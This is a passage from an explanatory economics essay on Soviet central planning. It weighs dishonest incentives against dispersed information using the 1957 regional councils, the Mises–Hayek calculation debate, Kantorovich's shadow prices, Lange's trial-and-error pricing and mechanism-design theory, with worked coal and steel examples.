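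This method cannot show whether the councils helped industry as a whole. A rougher calculation, which replaces the yearly adjustments with long-term trends, suggests that the councils raised growth in about 45 percent of regions and lowered it in the rest, with no effect on average. Markevich and Zhuravskaya caution that other events in those years could have affected these figures.

False reporting is another difficulty, because secretaries had more reason to exaggerate growth once their careers depended on it. The wave of padding in 1960 came in the middle of the reform. If the accounts of regions with many industries were easier to pad, some of the extra growth reported there was not real.

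Personal connections may have softened the rivalry. About 40 percent of secretaries had attended the Higher Party School in Moscow, where officials from different regions got to know each other. During the reform, their regions grew about 1 percentage point a year faster than others with average diversification. The school taught mainly ideology, so Markevich and Zhuravskaya think friendships explain the faster growth better than management training does. Specialisation also appeared to do less harm in these regions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

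China's economy was divided among provinces, and economists have attributed its faster growth than the Soviet Union's partly to competition between provincial leaders. But Chinese provinces were more self-sufficient than Russian regions, so the same competition could do less damage there.

### Did ending the reform slow the economy?

Vinokurov and Guryanov argue that the Soviet economy suffered when Khrushchev gave up on decentralisation. They use the synthetic control method, which combines other countries into a substitute for the one under study and looks for when the two diverge. Their substitute is roughly one-third Norway and two-thirds Japan. They chose these proportions using estimates of income per head for six dates between the years 1 and 1820.

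The Soviet Union stayed close to this substitute after the Second World War, and the creation of the councils in 1957 made no visible difference. But from 1963, just after Khrushchev had begun to reverse the reform, Soviet income per head fell behind by an estimated 12.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 20.5 percent). Toumanoff similarly found in 1987 that growth changed little when the councils appeared but slowed considerably when the ministries returned.

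Vinokurov and Guryanov acknowledge that estimates of income in the distant past are very rough and that the decline may have begun in 1959. The harvest failed in 1963, but they doubt this was the cause, because the gap did not close when harvests recovered. The gap also did not close after central planning ended.

The choice of countries is also a problem. Japan was in its post-war boom in the 1960s, so the Soviet Union could have fallen behind the substitute without doing any worse than before. The splitting of the party, which took effect in 1963, is another possible explanation for the timing. Markevich and Zhuravskaya found that industry in the affected regions grew between 1.6 and 2.6 percentage points a year more slowly, depending on the calculation. This could explain a bad start, but not a gap that persisted for decades after Brezhnev had reunited the party.

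The study is therefore weak evidence that the councils were worth keeping. Its finding that the 1957 reform made no visible difference is more useful here, because it agrees with the rougher regional calculation. If the reform mostly moved conflicts from one boundary to another, helping some regions and hurting others, the national figures would show little change.

### Rivalry or a narrow view?

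The steel minister in the example might have kept the steel because he would be blamed if repairs were late. He might also not have known that the southern tractor works was short of it. By the shared-goal test, fear of blame is an incentive problem, while ignorance is an information problem because it would remain even among officials who shared the same goals, or among copies of one AI model that each had a narrow role.

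Several pieces of evidence point to rivalry. The Tatar leaders refused to cooperate with Bashkiria, so they cannot simply have overlooked the possibility. Councils that diverted money from joint projects knew that the centre had meant it for something else. Kaganovich had overseen transport before he became its minister, so he probably already knew about the state of the railways, and his new post changed his responsibilities much more than his information.

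Ordzhonikidze's change of heart is harder to classify. As an inspector he saw managers breaking rules. After he became their minister, he also saw the late deliveries and changing plans that led them to do it. He may have defended them partly because he now understood their difficulties. If so, the control commission's view had been as narrow as the ministry's.

The slower growth of specialised regions fits both the incentive and the information explanation. A region that made mostly one thing depended on others for nearly everything else, so it would suffer whether its suppliers wanted to hurt it or did not know what it lacked. The party school evidence also fits both, since old classmates might do each other favours or just talk to each other more often.

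Correspondence between the councils could help to separate incentive problems from information problems. A council that refused a request knew about the need, but one that missed a delivery nobody had asked about may not have known.

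## What would a planner with honest subordinates still not have known?

Directors padded their reports and regional councils held back steel, so planners in Moscow never had accurate figures. The founders of the information explanation argued that even a planner with accurate figures would still lack essential knowledge.

### Costs without prices

In the socialist state Mises imagined in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), citizens could trade their rations, for example five cigarettes for a cigar, and use money among themselves. Officials could learn from these exchanges which goods people wanted most. But the state's steel and machine tools were never for sale, so they had no prices.

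A planner who knows what people want must still find the cheapest way to make it. Mises used the example of a new railway. Suppose one route needs 10,000 tons of steel and 2 million hours of work, and another needs 6,000 tons and 3 million hours. If a ton of steel is worth 200 hours of work, the first route is cheaper (4 million hours against 4.2 million). If it is worth 300, the second is cheaper (4.8 million against 5 million). Even if the engineers report every quantity truthfully, the planner cannot tell which route is cheaper without knowing how much work a ton of steel is worth.

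Some socialists proposed to count everything in hours of work. Mises answered with the example of two products that each take 10 hours in total. The first uses two units of a raw material, which take an hour each to produce, plus eight hours of further work. The second uses one unit and nine hours of further work. The two products count equally in the labour accounts, although the first uses twice as much of a material that may be running out.

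Mises made an exception for households, which can manage without prices because one person can oversee everything, and for an economy in which nothing ever changes, which could in theory do the same. He also made one for state enterprises inside a market economy, which can copy the prices and methods of the private firms around them.

The archives contain evidence of something like the railway problem on a national scale. Gregory found that the Politburo allocated investment in current rubles and that nobody seemed to know how much real investment the rubles bought. This ignorance also suited the builders, who accused Gosplan, the finance ministry or the state bank of sabotaging vital projects when they tried to impose some discipline on costs.

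Gregory also thinks that, without scarcity prices, leaders found it hard to tell large decisions from small ones, which would help explain why trivial matters took up so much of the Politburo's time.

### Knowledge on the spot

Mises argued that a planner lacks a unit of account, and Hayek added in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the planner also lacks the facts needed to plan. Hayek wrote that finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic if one mind had all the relevant information, but that nobody ever does. He had raised the issue in *Economics and Knowledge* (1937), where he complained that economists took for granted that people somehow learn what they need to make their plans fit together.

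Much of this knowledge concerns particular times and places. Hayek's examples include a half-idle machine, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies, and a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of cargo steamers. Statistics omit such details because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality. A balance for steel might show 100 tons needed and 100 tons available even though factories want 60 tons of sheet and 40 of rails and the mills have made 50 of each.

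Leaving decisions to the man on the spot solves only part of the problem, since he knows his own surroundings but not what is happening elsewhere. Hayek thought prices supplied the information he lacked. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users economise without needing to know which has happened.

This is true of a tin user deciding what to do this month, but less true of someone deciding whether to open a mine, who would want to know whether the shortage will last. Hayek claimed only that nobody had designed a substitute for prices that needed so little knowledge from each person, not that prices work perfectly.

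Hayek and Mises did not separate several difficulties that a planner would face even with honest subordinates. A steel director may not have time to report everything about his mill that could matter to somebody, so the planner has a problem of *collecting* information. The planner must then work out what thousands of such reports imply for one another, which is a problem of *computing*. By the time he has done so, a furnace may have cracked and his instructions will no longer fit the mill, which is a problem of *timeliness*. The director may also sense, from the sound of a furnace or the manner of a supplier, that something will go wrong next week without being able to say why. The philosopher Michael Polanyi later called this *tacit* knowledge, and a questionnaire cannot collect it even from a willing director.

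### An honest shortage

Computing is the easiest of these to isolate, because we can assume the planner has perfect figures. Suppose making a unit of steel takes 0.4 units of coal, making a unit of coal takes 0.2 units of steel (for rails, props and tools), and the country wants 100 units of steel for other purposes.

If the planner orders 100 units of steel and the 40 units of coal needed to make it, the mines will use 8 units of the steel, leaving only 92. Ordering 108 units of steel to make up for this raises the mills' coal needs to 43.2 units, so the mines need a little more steel, and so on.

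| Round | Steel ordered | Coal ordered | Shortfall in steel for other purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 8% |
| 2 | 108 | 43.2 | 0.64% |
| 3 | 108.64 | 43.46 | 0.05% |
| Exact answer | 108.70 | 43.48 | none |

Solving *s* = 100 + 0.2*c* and *c* = 0.4*s* together, where *s* is steel and *c* is coal, gives the exact answer. A planner who stops after one round creates an 8 percent shortage even if no one has lied to him. After *n* rounds the shortfall is (0.4 × 0.2)ⁿ, so here it shrinks quickly. If the two industries depended on each other more heavily, with 0.8 and 0.9 in place of 0.4 and 0.2, the first round would fall 72 percent short, and ten rounds would still leave a gap of almost 4 percent. A planner in a hurry might close that gap on paper by telling the mines to use less steel per ton of coal.

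Real planners had more than two goods to balance. In the early 1930s, Gosplan's fullest set of balances covered 42. Solving 42 equations exactly takes about 25,000 multiplications (roughly *n*³/3 for *n* goods). A clerk doing one a minute could finish in ten or eleven weeks, but would need almost 2,800 years for 1,000 goods. Yuri Maltsev, an émigré Soviet economist, writes in his foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay that the Soviet government eventually set 22 million prices. That figure includes varieties that no planner would have balanced separately, but it gives some idea of how much a few dozen balances left out.

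Maltsev also repeats the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko's joke that computers would need 30,000 years to work out one year's plan in full. Computing time is now a much weaker part of the information explanation. A modern supercomputer that performs a billion billion operations a second could solve 22 million such equations in an hour or two, if its memory could hold the table. But it would still need the right numbers. The 0.4 in the example is an average over old and new mills burning good and bad coal, and somebody has to measure it again whenever the mills or the coal change. The offices that fixed Soviet allocations often had no such norms and planned by intuition.

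### Prices from a calculation

The balances in the example make supply match demand, but they don't show whether the steel is going to the right users. The Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to answer that question in 1939, after a plywood trust asked him how to divide its logs among its machines. His method, now called *linear programming*, finds the most valuable plan that the available resources allow.

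Suppose a factory has 150 tons of steel and 100 hours of machine time. A tractor uses 2 tons and 1 hour, and a plough uses 1 ton and 1 hour. If the planner values a tractor at 5 points and a plough at 3, the best plan is to make 50 of each, which is worth 400 points.

The calculation also gives a value for each resource. One more ton of steel would let the factory make 51 tractors and 49 ploughs, for 402 points, so a ton is worth 2 points. By the same reasoning, an hour of machine time is worth 1 point. An engineer who has found a way to save a ton of steel by spending 3 extra hours can see, without recalculating the whole plan, that it isn't worth doing. Economists call these values *shadow prices*. Kantorovich had obtained without a market the sort of number that Mises thought only a market could provide. This is consistent with Hayek's account, since he held that even a single mind with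 all the facts would need such values to make small decisions.

Shadow prices go out of date when the figures behind them change. Suppose only 90 tons of steel arrive. The best plan is now 90 ploughs and no tractors, which leaves 10 machine hours idle. An extra hour is now worth nothing and an extra ton of steel is worth 3 points, so the engineer's idea is now a good one. If he keeps using last month's values, he will reject it, although nobody has deceived him and the mathematics is correct.

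The method also assumes that doubling the inputs doubles the output, which describes ploughs fairly well but dams poorly. The planner also has to supply the 5 and the 3. Inside one factory these can come from an official price list, but for a whole economy someone has to decide what a tractor is worth compared with a hospital bed or a ton of bread, and all the shadow prices depend on that decision. Kantorovich extended his method to the national economy in a book he could not publish until 1959, but it worked best inside a single enterprise, where one person could list all the machines. Even there, someone outside had to supply the 5 and the 3, and Mises had argued that a branch of an enterprise can keep useful accounts only because markets set prices for the goods and labour it uses.

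### Prices by trial and error

The Polish economist Oskar Lange offered a different answer in the 1930s that needed much less calculation. Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay describes the scheme. Households buy what they like in ordinary shops. A central board sets the prices of materials and machines, and managers must use the cheapest combination of inputs and produce until one more unit costs as much as its price. When something runs short, the board raises its price, and when stocks pile up, the board lowers it.

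Suppose the board first sets the price of coal at 10 rubles a ton, and the mines offer 80 tons while users ask for 100. When it raises the price to 12 rubles, the mines offer 90 tons and users ask for 90. The board has found the right price without knowing anything about mining, because it only had to compare the amounts offered and requested. Lange also thought that a board would judge long-term investment better than capital markets, which follow short-lived changes of opinion.

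Hayek replied in 1940 by asking, in Kochanowicz's summary, what would make managers follow the rules and who would check. To verify that a manager had chosen the cheapest method, an inspector would have to work out the cost of every alternative, which would take an enormous bureaucracy. Hayek also objected that a board would change its prices at intervals and set them for broad classes of goods, while real conditions change daily and differ from place to place. Some equipment, such as a turbine for a particular dam, is made only once, so trial and error cannot find its price.

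Under the shared-goal test, the objection about cheating no longer applies, because honest managers would look for the cheapest method without supervision. The objections about delay and broad classes remain. With honest managers, Lange's scheme would still do far better than a system of orders, because each manager could act on what he knew, including things he could not explain, without first reporting it.

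Soviet leaders never tried Lange's scheme, and they left alone shortages that its rule could have corrected. Maltsev cites official statistics that list 234 of 277 basic consumer goods as missing from state shops near the end of the Soviet period. He was a fierce opponent of socialism, but the empty shelves are not in dispute. A board following Lange would have raised the prices of these goods, and it would have needed no secret knowledge to do so. Soviet leaders paid growing subsidies to keep them low.

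### Caplan's challenge

That example suggests that missing information may not have been the main trouble. The economist Bryan Caplan made this case in "Is Socialism Really 'Impossible'?" (2004). He accepted that a socialist state could not calculate costs but denied that Mises had shown how much this matters. According to David Gordon's critical review, *Must Economies Be Rational?* (The Mises Review, 2004), Caplan pointed out that if less calculation causes some chaos, it does not follow that no calculation causes complete chaos. Mises had admitted that Robinson Crusoe could manage alone without prices, and Caplan asked whether Crusoe's economy would collapse when Friday arrived, or when a dozen more people did.

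Gordon answered that we can recognise chaos without knowing exactly where it begins, just as we can recognise a bald man without counting hairs. This is a fair defence of the word "chaos", but it doesn't settle the size of the effect, which Caplan said was an open question.

Caplan blamed bad incentives for the damage done by collectivising farms in poor countries, because those countries had done little economic calculation beforehand. In a 2006 Econlib post, he also cited the Soviet "link" experiments, which the American journalist Hedrick Smith had described. A link was a small team of farmers whose pay depended on its harvest. In one case, ten people got three times the yield from land that 80 people had worked at various times. In another, output per worker was 20 times that of neighbouring farms. The authorities ended the experiments, and Ivan Khudenko, who had run the largest, died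 in prison. A Soviet journalist explained that if Khudenko was right, the whole agricultural leadership was wrong.

The experiments are good evidence that better farming methods could threaten officials, but weaker evidence of how large the gains were. One experiment lasted a single harvest, the farmers may have been unusually able, and a comparison with 80 people who came and went exaggerates the difference per worker.

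The experiments changed who made decisions as well as how farmers were paid. A team of ten that looks after the same land all season learns which parts stay wet and can decide for itself when to sow. Hayek would have expected this to raise output even if the farmers' motivation had not changed. Collectivisation likewise changed more than incentives, because it took decisions away from the peasants who knew the fields. Caplan's argument therefore works better against Mises, whose subject was calculation, than against Hayek.

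### Lenin's planners

Boettke and Leeson, in *Socialism*, replied that Caplan had misunderstood the claim. They argue that Mises assumed good motives to show that socialism would fail even in the most favourable case. They take his "impossible" to mean that state ownership could not achieve what socialists wanted from it, which was enough production to end scarcity. This reading makes the claim easier to defend but weaker as a criticism of socialism, since no economic system has ended scarcity.

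Boettke and Leeson also offer evidence from War Communism (1918–21), when Lenin's government came closest to abolishing markets. It nationalised large-scale industry in June 1918 and, in November 1920, workshops with as few as ten workers. It also tried to replace money with accounting units. Production fell far below its pre-war level. Boettke and Leeson quote Lenin and other leaders who worried constantly about accounting and hardly at all about incentives. Nikolai Bukharin, one of the party's main theorists, imagined workers following statistical reports as an orchestra follows its conductor. In 1925 he called Mises one of communism's most learned critics.

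These quotations show what the planners thought about, which is a poor guide to what went wrong. Revolutionaries who expected socialism to change how people behaved had little reason to worry about incentives. When Lenin demanded the "strictest" accounting and control, he may partly have meant control over people who stole. There was also a civil war, though Boettke and Leeson note that centralisation began before it and continued after most of the fighting had ended.

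Boettke and Leeson think nobody can accurately separate the effects of incentives from those of calculation. They argue only that putting calculation first is as plausible as putting incentives first. Gordon adds that the Soviet Union could consult world market prices, so its history could not refute Mises. By the same reasoning, its collapse could not prove him right.

### Factories measured against each other

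Some economists have tried to measure the waste directly. In *Measuring Enterprise Efficiency in the Soviet Union* (1985), Danilin, Materov, Rosefielde and Lovell compared Soviet cotton-refining plants with one another to estimate the most that a plant could produce from given amounts of labour, equipment and raw cotton. On average, the plants produced a little over 90 percent of this maximum. The economist Peter Murrell reviewed a range of such comparisons in *Can Neoclassical Economics Underpin the Reform of Centrally Planned Economies?* (1991) and found little sign that planned economies were less efficient than market economies in this sense. In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Barkley Rosser similarly argued that Soviet producers had become good at using technology that hardly changed.

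These results don't rule out the hoarding and hidden capacity that so many accounts describe, because the method would miss much of both. It measures each plant against the best Soviet plants, so if every director hid a fifth of what his factory could make, the average plant could still score above 90 percent. The plants supplied the figures themselves, so padding would distort the scores. The method also takes each plant's inputs as given. A refinery might make full use of workers and machines that would have been worth more elsewhere, and Mises was worried about this kind of waste.

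The studies count against one version of the incentive explanation, in which some directors ran their plants far worse than others. They do not show how much output directors as a group held back, how badly the centre allocated resources, or how much the country lost by not inventing things.

### Why growth slowed

In *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world, after allowing for how much each country invested and how educated its people were. They found no slowdown in productivity growth. Soviet industry kept adding machines much faster than workers, and each new machine added less than the one before, as a second tractor adds little on a farm with one driver. This happens in market economies too, but they estimated that substituting machines for workers was unusually hard in Soviet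 industry. Heavy military spending also seems to have contributed to the decline.

Robert Allen, in *Farm to Factory* (2003), gave more weight to the leaders' decisions. Growth was fast while the state could move underemployed peasants into new factories. When this labor ran out, the leaders spent heavily on re-equipping old plants and on opening up Siberia, where fuel and minerals were expensive to extract, and military research took many of the best scientists.

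Neither account can show how much of the failure came from bad incentives and how much from missing information. Managers who could not easily replace workers with machines may have lacked a reason to try, or may not have known how. Money may have gone to old plants because ministries lobbied for their own factories, or because planners without meaningful prices could not see that a new plant elsewhere would have been cheaper. Both explanations also have trouble with the timing, since growth was fast in the 1930s, when managers already had reasons to lie and planners knew less than they did in 1980. The information explanation has some advantage here, because an economy becomes harder to plan as it makes more products, but more products also give officials more ways to hide things.

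## Can the two problems be separated in theory?

Soviet history mixes dishonest reports with scattered knowledge, but in a model an economist can take one away and keep the other.

### One load of coal

Suppose a planner has one load of coal and two power plants that could burn it. The coal is worth either 10 or 2 to each plant, independently and with equal chances. A planner who knows both values sends the coal to a plant that values it at 10 whenever there is one. That happens three times in four, so the coal is worth 8 on average (¾ × 10 + ¼ × 2). A planner who knows neither value can do no better than choose a plant at random, which yields 6 on average.

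If each director wants the coal for his own plant and there is no penalty for lying, both always claim 10. The planner learns nothing from their reports and gets 6. If the directors want what the planner wants, they tell the truth and he gets 8.

Now suppose the reports are a month old when the coal arrives. Half the time, a plant's circumstances have changed, and the coal is again equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 there. Coal sent to a plant that honestly reported 10 is then worth 8 on average, and coal sent to one that reported 2 is worth 4. The planner gets an average of 7 (¾ × 8 + ¼ × 4).

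| Average value of the coal | Up-to-date reports | Month-old reports |
|---|---|---|
| Directors tell the truth | 8 | 7 |
| Directors always claim 10 | 6 | 6 |

When reports are up to date, the gap between 6 and 8 is the incentive problem. When directors are honest, the gap between 7 and 8 is the information problem.

The combined loss is smaller than the sum of these two losses. A planner with month-old reports from dishonest directors loses 2, not 3. If he only speeds up the reports, he gains nothing, because he gets the same lies sooner. If he makes the directors honest, he gains 1, and he can then gain another 1 by speeding up the reports. The share of the loss we blame on each problem therefore depends on which one we imagine fixing first. For example, a claim that half of Soviet waste came from bad incentives means little unless we also specify what happens to the information.

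### Economies as rules for sending messages

Myerson argues in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), that the debate over socialist planning was inconclusive because economists had a theory of prices but no theory of other institutions. They could prove that free markets work well under certain conditions, but not that a command economy would do worse. Hayek suggested in 1945 that economists should compare institutions by how well they communicate scattered knowledge. Maskin writes in *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design* (2015) that the planning debate directly inspired Leonid Hurwicz, a Moscow-born American economist, to express this idea mathematically.

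In 1960 Hurwicz defined a *mechanism* as a system in which people send messages to one another or to a centre, and a fixed rule turns every combination of messages into an outcome. Markets and ministries are both mechanisms. In a very simple mechanism, two plants each claim a value for some coal, and the coal goes to the plant that claims the higher value, with a coin toss to settle ties.

Economists first used this definition to measure how much communication a mechanism needs, leaving motives aside. Maskin describes the result that made Hayek's claim precise, which Mount and Reiter proved in 1974 and Jordan extended in 1982. If people trade 1,000 goods in a market, each person has to announce 999 quantities and know 999 prices (the last of each follows from the others). No other mechanism can reach an efficient outcome, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, with less communication.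 Any other mechanism that does so and also leaves nobody worse off than before needs more. The version Maskin presents covers people who trade fixed stocks of goods and don't otherwise affect each other, so it has little bearing on production, such as steelmaking.

Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, points out that when there is pollution, or when the future has no end date, there may be no limit to how many numbers people have to exchange, even if everyone is truthful and follows the rules.

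In 1972 Hurwicz asked whether people would want to send truthful messages. Myerson regards this question as the major advance on Hayek, who had explained why institutions must communicate knowledge but not why anyone would share it. Maskin gives Hayek more credit and finds an early version of the incentive argument in his 1945 essay. Hayek had certainly noticed the incentive problem in Lange's scheme, but he had no way to analyse it.

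Hurwicz proved that in an ordinary trading economy, no mechanism can be efficient, be voluntary, and make honesty everyone's best choice whatever the others do. Myerson's lecture gives an example of a similar loss of efficiency. A seller values an object at 0 or 80 and a buyer values it at 20 or 100, each with equal chances, and neither knows the other's value. Under the best voluntary scheme that keeps both honest, they miss a worthwhile trade one time in twelve. If the buyer had owned the object from the start, a fixed price of 50 would have produced every worthwhile trade. Initial ownership can therefore affect efficiency even when everyone is free to trade.

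### A planner who does the lying himself

There are too many possible mechanisms to check one by one. In the 1970s several economists independently found a shortcut called the *revelation principle*.

A director who needs 1,000 tons of steel will ask for 2,000 if his ministry halves every request. The ministry could instead ask for the true figure, double it, and then halve it. The director would still get 1,000 tons, and he would have no reason to lie, because the ministry would already be inflating his request by the amount that suited him best. The same method works for any negotiation, auction or bureaucratic game that has settled into a stable pattern. A mediator can ask everyone for the truth, work out what each person would have done in the original game, and carry out the result.

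Economists therefore need to search only among incentive-compatible rules to find the best that any institution could achieve. This field became known as mechanism design, and Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for their work on it.

This argument assumes that the mediator keeps his word and that people can tell him everything they know without spending time or effort. Soviet planners who raised a director's target after a good year broke their word. The second assumption removes most of the information problem, which is how mechanism design in this form isolates the incentive problem.

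### What honesty costs

The coal planner can make selfish directors honest by charging them for coal. For example, if one plant claims 10 and the other claims 2, the first gets the coal and pays 6. If the claims are equal, a coin toss decides which plant gets the coal, and the winner pays what it claimed.

A plant that values the coal at 10 and faces a rival claiming 2 gains 4 by telling the truth. If it claims 2, it has a half chance of winning the toss and gaining 8, which also averages 4, so it gains no advantage by lying. The planner could charge slightly less than 6 to make honesty strictly better. A plant that values the coal at 2 would lose money by claiming 10. The planner therefore gets honest reports and the full value of 8, much as the Soviet bonus of 1971 was supposed to get honest forecasts.

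But the plants keep part of that value. Half the time exactly one plant values the coal at 10, and it keeps 4, so on average the plants together keep 2 and the planner collects 6. The 2 is an *information rent*, which people receive because they know something the planner cannot see.

The planner could get rid of the rent by charging 10 and refusing the coal to anyone who claims less. He would then collect 7.5 on average, but a quarter of the time the coal would go unused. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) gives a similar example from auctions. If bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a seller who wants to maximize revenue should refuse any bid below 50, even though the object will sometimes go unsold.

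Shared projects are harder to pay for. Suppose the two plants could share a rail siding that costs 11, and each values it at 10 or 2 as before. The siding is worth building unless both values are 2. Under a scheme that Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed in the early 1970s, the planner builds it if the claims add up to more than the cost, and each plant pays the cost minus the other's claim. Each plant then does best by claiming its true value. But if both value the siding at 10, each pays 1 and the planner is 9 short. If only one does, that plant pays 9, the other pays 1, and the planner is 1 short.

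A better scheme could narrow this gap but not close it, as long as either plant is free to refuse. A plant that values the siding at 10 could claim 2 and still get it half the time, so the planner has to leave it an average gain of at least 4 for reporting truthfully. Each plant has the high value half the time, so the two plants' combined gain must average at least 4, but the siding creates on average only 2.75 more than it costs (¼ × 9 + ½ × 1).

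According to the Academy, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 how to balance the budget if nobody can refuse to take part. A ministry can compel its factories to take part, so this condition need not be as much of a problem for a planner as for neighbours sharing a drain. Soviet planners had a different problem, because charges influence only people who mind paying them. A director whose ministry covered his losses could have claimed 10 and left the ministry to pay the charge.

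### Directors who want the same thing

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner took the opposite approach in their theory of teams, published as a book in 1972. A team consists of people who share an objective but observe different things. As Pratt and Zeckhauser explain, its members need no incentive to cooperate, so the only obstacle is the cost and difficulty of passing on information. A central authority decides in advance what each member should say and do in response to what he observes. AI copies that really shared a goal would be a team in this sense.

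A coal team could do well without any reports. Suppose the first plant always sends a truck to meet the train, and the second sends one only on days when the coal is worth 10 to it, and then takes the load. Half the time the second plant gets coal worth 10, and otherwise the first gets coal worth 6 on average, so the team averages 8. The rule wastes some truck journeys, but it recovers the 1 that month-old reports would lose, because the plants decide who gets the coal when it arrives. A selfish second plant would send a truck every day, and the average would fall back to 6.

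The size of an information problem depends partly on who makes the decision and when, and people who trust each other can change those arrangements more easily.

Working out good rules becomes much harder when today's choices affect tomorrow's. Suppose coal arrives every day for five days, two plants can store it, and each plant sees only its own needs, which take one of two values each day. A plant's rulebook must cover every sequence of values it might have seen, which means 2 cases on the first day, 4 on the second, and so on up to 32 on the fifth, or 62 in all. With a yes or no for each case, one plant has 2⁶² possible rulebooks, about 4.6 billion billion. The best one also depends on the other plant's rulebook.

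Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no method can always avoid this kind of explosion. They studied agents who share one reward, see different things and follow rules worked out beforehand. When a single agent sees everything, a computer can find the best rules in time that grows as a polynomial of the problem's size. When two or more agents each see only part, no polynomial-time method exists, and the worst-case time probably grows as an exponential of an exponential. The problem is probably also hard for a single agent with a partial view, but less so.

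The proof relies on an artificial puzzle. Each of two agents sees one square of a huge grid and picks a tile for it, and both lose if the two tiles could not belong to one consistent pattern. Power plants have more regular problems, and a nearly optimal rulebook may be easy to find. The difficulty also depends on the agents not talking, because agents who immediately shared everything they saw could act as a single agent.

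### A billion prices

Allocation also requires a minimum amount of communication, which for one load of coal is a single answer. The planner can ask the second plant whether the coal is worth more than 6 to it, and send the load to the first plant if not.

Now suppose there are several goods, and the value of each depends on which others a plant gets. A turbine, for example, is worth little without its generator. Nisan and Segal, in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, show that any exchange of messages that finds the best way to divide *L* indivisible items between two users must also reveal a price for every bundle. There are 2ᴸ − 1 bundles, so ten items require 1,023 prices and thirty require more than a billion. They also show that it can take an exponential amount of communication just to guarantee a better result than selling everything as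 a single lot.

Honesty doesn't reduce this burden. *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (Segal, 2007) assumes sincere participants and reaches a similar conclusion for a wide range of goals. This is good evidence for Hayek's belief that prices are hard to do without, since even a planner who never mentioned prices would have to discover them. But it also counts against the ordinary market, which uses one price per good rather than a billion prices. The bounds describe worst cases, and they matter more for indivisible goods such as turbines and dams than for coal, which is easy to divide.

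### Directors who do not look

So far each plant has known its own value. Suppose instead that a director has to spend time with his engineers to find out, and that this time is worth 1. Learning one plant's value is enough to raise the average from 6 to 8, so a team would have one director find out. But a director on a fixed salary who doesn't care where the coal goes wouldn't bother. He would truthfully report that he did not know, and the planner would get an average of 6.

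This is an incentive problem by the shared-goal test, because a director who cared about the result would have looked. But the planner's files would contain an honest report with a gap, which a historian would probably take for an information problem.

Myerson's lecture helps explain why the gap is hard to close. In one of his examples, a project costs 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds. A diligent manager succeeds half the time. One who abuses his position succeeds a quarter of the time but takes benefits worth 30 for himself. To keep him diligent, society must pay him at least 120 for success, or 60 on average. The project returns 120 on average, so society loses 40 after covering its cost and his pay. It can break even only if the manager puts 40 of his own money at risk. Myerson concludes that Soviet industrialisation may have required either a privileged class of managers or forced labour.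 He chose the numbers to illustrate the point, so they don't measure how large the effect was.

In Myerson's second example, only the manager knows whether he is competent. If he gains nothing from running the project, he has no reason to lie about his competence, and society loses nothing by getting the truth from him. A stake in the outcome therefore gives people a reason to work but also a reason to lie, and removing the stake removes both. Myerson doesn't discuss gathering information, but it is a kind of hidden effort, so the same conflict should apply.

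In the coal example, a well-chosen price solves both problems. Suppose the planner offers the coal to the first plant for 6, its average value to the second plant. A director whose plant keeps the gain buys the coal only if it is worth 10 to him, so he gains 4 half the time, or 2 on average. This equals the value of his enquiry to the country, and he will spend 1 on the enquiry to earn it. At a price of 9 he would gain only 0.5 on average and wouldn't enquire. The planner therefore needs some information about the second plant before he can give the first director a good reason to enquire.

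Indifference may have caused some of the overload behind the missing vehicle norms and the three-person price office. Both looked like plain cases of overload because nobody profited from them, but few officials would have profited from compiling the norms or asking for more staff either.

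## What happened when reforms changed incentives or information?

Governments that reformed planned economies could not change one thing at a time, but some reforms mainly changed what managers gained from their decisions, and others mainly changed what officials could find out. The results are rough evidence about whether poor incentives or poor information did more harm, as long as we account for what each reform left unchanged.

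### Factories that could choose their suppliers

The supply troubles of 1929 and 1930 convinced Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran Soviet industry, that factories should arrange deliveries with one another. Gregory and Harrison, drawing on the historian R. W. Davies, report that by 1931 he wanted each factory to fund itself from its customers' payments. A factory that broke its contract would get nothing from the buyer or the bank, and its director would need "a very hard think" about how to pay wages. Some of his officials also wanted many prices to move freely and factories to repay the money they received for investment.

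At the end of 1932 Ordzhonikidze suddenly cancelled the central plans for supplying equipment to the iron, steel, coal and oil industries in 1933. He told the makers and users to settle matters themselves, which caused panic. The makers had no instructions about whom to serve first, and the law made it a crime to refuse an order. The buyers tried to place hugely inflated orders but could place only a small fraction of them. Ordzhonikidze then asked a conference of industry representatives in Moscow to match orders with supplies, but in the spring of 1933 the Politburo had the boldest reformers dismissed.

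Ordzhonikidze removed the planner without introducing market prices or firm budgets. Suppose the factories could make 100 pumps and the mines ordered 400. In a market, the factories would raise the price until some mines decided to do without. Soviet factories could not openly do this, and the mines did not expect to go bankrupt, so nothing limited their orders. Greed explains much of the excess, but even if the mines had been honest and ordered only 150 pumps, the factories would not have known which 50 orders mattered least.

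He also had little time and few allies. Stalin and Molotov regarded money and cost accounting as temporary measures. Davies doubts the system could have worked at all in 1932, because the state was trying to invest so much that claims on equipment far exceeded what the factories could make.

Gregory and Harrison think the stalemate of 1933 lasted until the Soviet Union collapsed. Directors wanted independence because their superiors kept changing their orders. When they got it, they used it to grab resources because they expected their superiors to take back any savings. Their superiors then intervened to restore order, as the directors had expected.

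### Profit and sales in place of output

In September 1962 the party newspaper *Pravda* published an article by Evsei Liberman, a Kharkov professor who wanted to reward enterprises for making a profit. In 1964 the government tried a similar idea at a group of factories that included Bolshevichka in Moscow and Mayak in Gorky. These factories took orders from shops instead of the central supply agency, could charge more for better goods, and paid bonuses that depended on profits and sales.

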